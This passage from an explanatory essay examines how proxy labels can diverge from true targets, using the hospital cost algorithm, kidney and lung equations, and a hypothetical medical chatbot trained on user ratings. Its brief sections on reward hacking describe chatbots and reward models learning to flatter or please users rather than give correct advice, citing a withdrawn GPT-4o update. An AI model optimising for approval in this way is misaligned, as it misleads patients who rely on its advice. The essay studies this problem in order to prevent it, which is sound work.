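where D is the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when the new policy often reaches situations that were rare under the old one. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If D is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If D is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the system might be worse than before.

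It also matters what the penalty measures. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probability of each action. In the insulin test, this did no better than the base policy, because giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little but eventually leads to dangerous blood sugar. Penalising changes in patients' resulting blood sugar levels worked much better. The published results use the best strength for each penalty, which would be hard to find without a way to measure the true reward.

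Laidlaw and colleagues cite the hospital algorithm among the real-world harms of reward hacking, but the audit does not show that it meets their definition. The audit compared the cost scores with better labels, not with the hospital's earlier way of choosing patients. The patients with the highest scores were much sicker than average, so the algorithm may well have been better than choosing at random. The algorithm ranked patients by a faulty measure but did not search for ways to raise their bills.

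A penalty for leaving the base policy cannot correct a fault that already exists in the reward for ordinary answers. If raters prefer the more agreeable of these answers, the reward model will learn that preference even if the language model stays close to the base policy. The language model test could not detect this because its "true" reward came from a larger reward model, not from people.

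## How a target can be chosen and checked

Researchers found the fault in the hospital cost algorithm only after it was in use, but developers can look for such faults earlier. Suppose a company is building a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their symptoms. It plans to train the chatbot on two million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of an earlier version.

### Starting from the decision

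It is tempting to start with the data and ask what a model could predict from them. A safer order is:

1. State the decision that the system will inform, and who makes it.
2. Describe the result that users would want if they could measure anything.
3. Only then list the available labels, and write down every assumption that connects each label to that result.

*Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* uses a similar order, with a model's purpose first and its data third.

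The care management programmes illustrate the last step. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes their aim as helping the patients who would benefit most. Predicting cost serves that aim only if the most expensive patients are the neediest and the neediest patients benefit most. The hospital audit disproved the first assumption, and the later study of Medicaid patients in Washington State cast doubt on the second.

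A patient using the chatbot decides whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or wait. The result is good if the patient does what a careful doctor with all the facts would advise. If the company uses patients' ratings as the label, it must assume that patients can recognise good advice and rate answers on that basis, but a frightened man with chest pain may well prefer to hear that he has indigestion.

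To help with this step, developers can use a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which they imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. For example, a model that perfectly predicted thumbs-up ratings would predict when telling the man he has indigestion would earn a thumbs-up, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, report that researchers who applied the test to a child welfare tool found concerns about what its labels measured. The test is free, but it finds only the problems that participants think of.

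### Tests from measurement theory

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach adapt social science methods to algorithms. They begin with reliability. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the score was measuring something other than effectiveness.

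A measure can be reliable and still wrong, so they add seven tests of validity. The table lists their findings for cost as a measure of need and the questions the chatbot company might ask about its ratings.

| Validity test | What it asks | Cost as a measure of need | Questions about the chatbot's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Mostly | Do nonsensical answers get low ratings? |
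| Content | Does the measure capture the whole concept and nothing else? | No, cost also reflects access to care | Do ratings also reflect tone and reassurance? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? | Not applied | Do ratings agree with doctors' grades? |
| Discriminant | Does it vary with things it should not? | Yes, with race | Do longer answers with the same advice score higher? |
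| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | No, Black patients with similar costs were less healthy | Do patients who got highly rated advice avoid emergencies? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about the concept? | Not applied | Do ratings fall when the chatbot lacks key facts? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | It worsened racial disparities | Do more patients delay urgent care? |

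Predictive validity is the most useful of these for finding a bad label, because it requires a comparison with something other than the label. The discriminant test is weaker than Jacobs and Wallach suggest. They treat it as a warning sign that only 18% of the patients the cost algorithm selected were Black, but that figure would have alarmed only someone who already knew how much sicker Black patients were.

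The convergent test can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a crime risk score based on arrests would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, even though they all miss crimes that lead to no arrest. The chatbot company would make the same mistake if it checked one set of user ratings against another.

An evaluator might instead use a second language model to grade the first one's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to these AI judges and separates random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. A judge that always gives higher grades to confident answers could grade the same answer identically every time and still be wrong.

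Jacobs and Wallach chose cases where the harm was already known. Their examples show that the tests can explain a failure, but they don't show how often a team using the tests would have prevented one.

### Listing the ways a label can go wrong

Guerdan and colleagues offer a more specific checklist. They identify five ways in which a proxy label can mislead people about a target. Their framework covers models that predict an outcome to help someone decide, and excludes generative models and reinforcement learning, so applying it to a chatbot stretches it. It fits best if the company replaces ratings with a label based on what happened to patients afterwards, such as whether they needed hospital treatment within a week:

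- **Measurement error.** The label differs systematically from the target. Some patients who need hospital treatment never get it.
- **Intervention effects.** The advice changes the outcome. A patient whom the chatbot sends to a doctor in time may avoid hospital, so the warning looks like a false alarm.
- **Selective labels.** The records show what happened after the advice the patient received, but not what would have happened after different advice.
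- **Selection bias.** Past advice depended on the patient. If the old chatbot sent nearly all older people to a doctor, the company has few records of older people who waited.
- **Confounding.** Something missing from the records affected both the advice and the outcome. A nurse who phoned the patient may have heard them struggling for breath and overruled the chatbot.

Recruiting a representative set of users would not remove any of these problems, since they all arise after the patient has asked a question.

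Researchers often ignore the gap between a label and its target. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of a predictive model. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the label as identical to the target, assumed that the person and the model saw the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. Only one of the other six examined measurement error.

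Once developers have identified a possible error, they can calculate how large it would have to be to change their conclusion. This is a sensitivity analysis. Suppose users like 80% of the answers from version A of the chatbot and 76% of those from version B. If they like 85% of good answers and 50% of bad ones from either version, the share of good answers is

(0.80 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 86% for A, and (0.76 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 74% for B.

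But A's bad answers may be more flattering. If users like 70% of them, only 67% of A's answers are good, and B is the better chatbot. A's lead disappears once users like about 66% of its bad answers. The ratings don't measure how often users like A's bad answers, so the company needs to find that out separately.

### Training on several labels

Developers can also train the same model on each plausible label, keeping the patients and inputs fixed, and compare the results. In the hospital audit, changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. The comparison takes little extra work when the records already contain the labels.

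Guerdan and colleagues recommend a check they call outcome cross-validation, in which a model trained on one proxy is also tested on how well it predicts the others. They take strong results on all of them as evidence that the proxy is suitable. The hospital experiment gives reason for caution, because each of its models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well but they selected quite different patients. Developers should therefore compare who the models select as well as how accurate they are.

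The chatbot company could train one copy on ratings, another on whether patients came back with the same complaint, and a third on a smaller set of doctors' grades. It could then give all three the same thousand questions and read the answers that differ most. If the copy trained on ratings sends fewer people with chest pain to hospital than the others, the choice of label clearly matters. The comparison does not show which copy is right, a problem the study of patients with opioid addiction also faced when its four labels gave conflicting results. Even if the copies agree, their labels may share a fault.

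### Keeping a sample measured on the target

The strongest check is to measure the target itself in a small number of cases. The steps are simple, although the measurement may not be:

1. Draw cases at random from those the system will handle, with extra cases from small groups.
2. Measure the target as well as possible, without showing the people who measure it the label or the model's output.
3. Keep these cases out of training.
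4. Compare them with both the label and the model's output, separately for each group.
5. Draw a new sample whenever the system changes.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain why ordinary test data cannot replace such a sample. If bias entered through how developers framed the problem or measured the outcome, nobody can detect it from the recorded data without knowing how it arose. Comparing accuracy between groups does not solve this problem, because even the best possible model trained on representative data will usually perform differently across groups if, for example, a disease is more common in one of them.

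Kidney research has the best evidence that direct measurement works. Researchers measured filtration directly in the test participants, so they could see how dropping race or switching to cystatin C changed the errors in the estimates. More creatinine tests, however many, would not have shown either result.

A panel of doctors could grade a few hundred of the chatbot's conversations, using each patient's records and later diagnosis. If about 10% of answers are unsafe, 280 graded answers from each of two groups would be enough to estimate the difference between the groups' rates of unsafe answers to within about 5 percentage points. That is far fewer than the two million ratings. A representative sample matters here, because a panel that graded only young patients' conversations would miss dangers to older ones.

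The company would need new grades after each round of training, since a chatbot trained to please users may learn new ways to please them. OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update despite good user ratings. Doctors' grades are not the final target either, because a patient may ignore good advice.

### When people disagree about the target

None of these checks can settle what the target should be. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes over how to measure an agreed concept from disputes over what the concept means, which they regard as disputes about values. They want people to debate those values openly instead of choosing a formula that leaves them unstated. Some targets also can't be measured directly. For example, doctors can't measure what a sick person's lung function would be if that person were healthy, so they have to choose a standard without that measurement.

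In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) argue that human values enter even the simple equation used to estimate kidney function. Researchers chose whose data to use, aimed mainly to match measured filtration, and decided how much error was acceptable. Doctors and officials then chose the cutoffs for treatment. Language models involve similar choices on a larger scale. About 40 contractors supplied the human feedback for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

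Accuracy is a chosen goal, but once doctors have agreed that they want to know the filtration rate, measurements can show which equation comes closer to it, so not every question about the equation is a matter of opinion.

Yu and colleagues' main example is harder to settle. A healthy 14-year-old boy is short, but not unusually so, and his growth hormone is slightly below the usual American cutoff. Two years of daily injections might add little or nothing to his adult height and carry a small risk of side effects. His doctor might think the likely benefit doesn't justify the treatment, but the boy might want it for two extra centimetres. Yu and colleagues show how a user can tell GPT-4 to consider the case as the doctor, the insurer or the parents. A company that trains a medical chatbot has to decide whose view the chatbot takes when nobody specifies one.

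Medical decision analysis can make these differences explicit by separating the chance of an outcome from how much someone cares about it. In a method called the standard gamble, people choose between living with an illness for certain and a gamble that gives them full health with probability p and death otherwise. If someone finds the two equally attractive when p is 0.9, the illness has a value of 0.9 for them, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

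The same reasoning applies to chest pain. Suppose a patient considers a missed heart attack 20 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. If r is the risk of a heart attack, the patient should go when

20 × r > 1 − r,

or when the risk is above about 5%. An insurer that thinks a missed heart attack is only five times as bad would set the threshold at about 17%. At a risk of 10%, they want the chatbot to give opposite advice, even though they agree on the medical facts.

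Yu and colleagues warn that answers to such questions depend on how the choices are presented, and that competing parties may have values that can't be reconciled. A group's average may also be wrong for an individual patient.

### What patients and professionals say about race

Surveys show that opinions on race in clinical algorithms can diverge widely. *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* describes a January 2026 survey of 994 adults in 43 countries. Participants preferred race-specific versions of the lung, kidney and heart calculators to race-free ones. For lung function, Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the averaged equation.

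By contrast, 64% of the 66 American lung specialists surveyed in 2024 for *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) recommended race-neutral equations, and 9% recommended race-specific equations alone. But only 29% of those invited replied, 95% of respondents worked in academic medicine, and only one was Black. Of those who answered two questions on how the equations affect Black and White patients' results, about half got both right.

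*Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,750 US adults and weighted the answers to represent the country. It found that 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. The wording probably helped the first option, since few people want their doctor to ignore information. Black (29%) and Hispanic (30%) respondents were more likely than White or Asian respondents (17% each) to want race left out. A national average mostly reflects the White majority, so a representative survey does not settle how much weight to give the people most affected by race corrections.

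Patients also differ from reformers about what should replace race. In Diao and colleagues' survey, 9% of respondents were uncomfortable with a cancer risk calculator using race, 22% with it using postcode and 39% with it using income. Only 8% were uncomfortable if a doctor discussed how and why they were using race, compared with 31% if the doctor used it without asking. But only 9% remembered ever being told that race had affected their care.

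These surveys mostly covered which inputs an algorithm should use. A patient can approve of including race in a lung function equation without having considered whether "normal" should mean typical for their group or free of the effects of pollution and poverty. Developers who want the public's help in choosing a target need to ask about the target itself, with examples of who would gain and lose.

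### What rules and guidelines require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 emphasizes representative data, but it also partly addresses the choice of target. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It also requires developers to examine the data for harmful biases and to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

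The makers of the cost algorithm could have met that last requirement by writing that spending represents need. An auditor could then at least have challenged that statement. But Article 10 does not explicitly require developers to test the assumption against a direct measure of the target, and medical bills can be complete, representative and free of errors even when spending is a poor measure of need.

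The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A medical chatbot would come under Article 10 only if it counted as high-risk, for instance as a medical device that needs outside approval.

A 2024 US federal rule under the Affordable Care Act prohibited health care providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use.

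The duty to identify tools focuses on their inputs. The cost algorithm would have fallen under it because it used age and sex, but a hospital that checked the inputs for race would not have found it. The general ban is broader and could cover a biased label, but someone would have to discover the bias first.

Medical societies have mostly revised their equations without drawing on computer scientists' research into fairness. Adibi and Sadatsafavi examined seven key reports from societies that reconsidered the use of race. None cited a paper from the main conference on algorithmic fairness or from a major machine learning conference, and none used the field's terms. Likewise, only 1.3% of the 39,203 citations in that fairness conference's papers from 2022 to 2024 were to leading medical journals.

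Lung researchers worked out independently that equal scores should imply equal prognosis, and their recommendation is not wrong just because it doesn't cite the fairness literature. But they could have learned from that literature that a standard with this property would conflict with equal treatment in hiring.

### Decisions for which no label will do

Better labels may not be enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that institutions should presume it illegitimate to base decisions about people on machine-learning predictions of their futures. One of their seven objections is the mismatch between label and target. Others are that a good prediction may not identify a good intervention, that many social outcomes are hard to predict, and that people change their behaviour to improve their scores.

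They applied the objections to eight widely used or consequential systems, including Impact Pro, the product identified as the hospital cost algorithm. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. Because the problems recur, they want developers to justify a system before using it, rather than leave critics to prove harm afterwards.

One example is a proposed score for allocating kidney transplants, which would have prioritized patients by how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. Even a perfectly accurate score would have given some patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. This was one reason the proposal failed.

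Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives, such as simple eligibility rules, more resources to reduce the need for rationing, and partial lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Simple rules can still rely on flawed measurements. The requirement that a transplant candidate have an eGFR of 20 or below is a simple rule, but the race term in the eGFR equation still delayed some Black patients. Much of the evidence for the seven objections is indirect, and a flawed prediction may still help more people than the available alternative. Wang and colleagues accept that a system could be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm.

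A partial lottery looks most attractive when many people qualify and nobody knows who would benefit most. If 1,000 patients met the health criteria for a care programme with 200 places, the hospital could draw names. It could then compare the patients who got a place with those who did not to measure the programme's benefit directly, which medical bills and illness counts cannot do.
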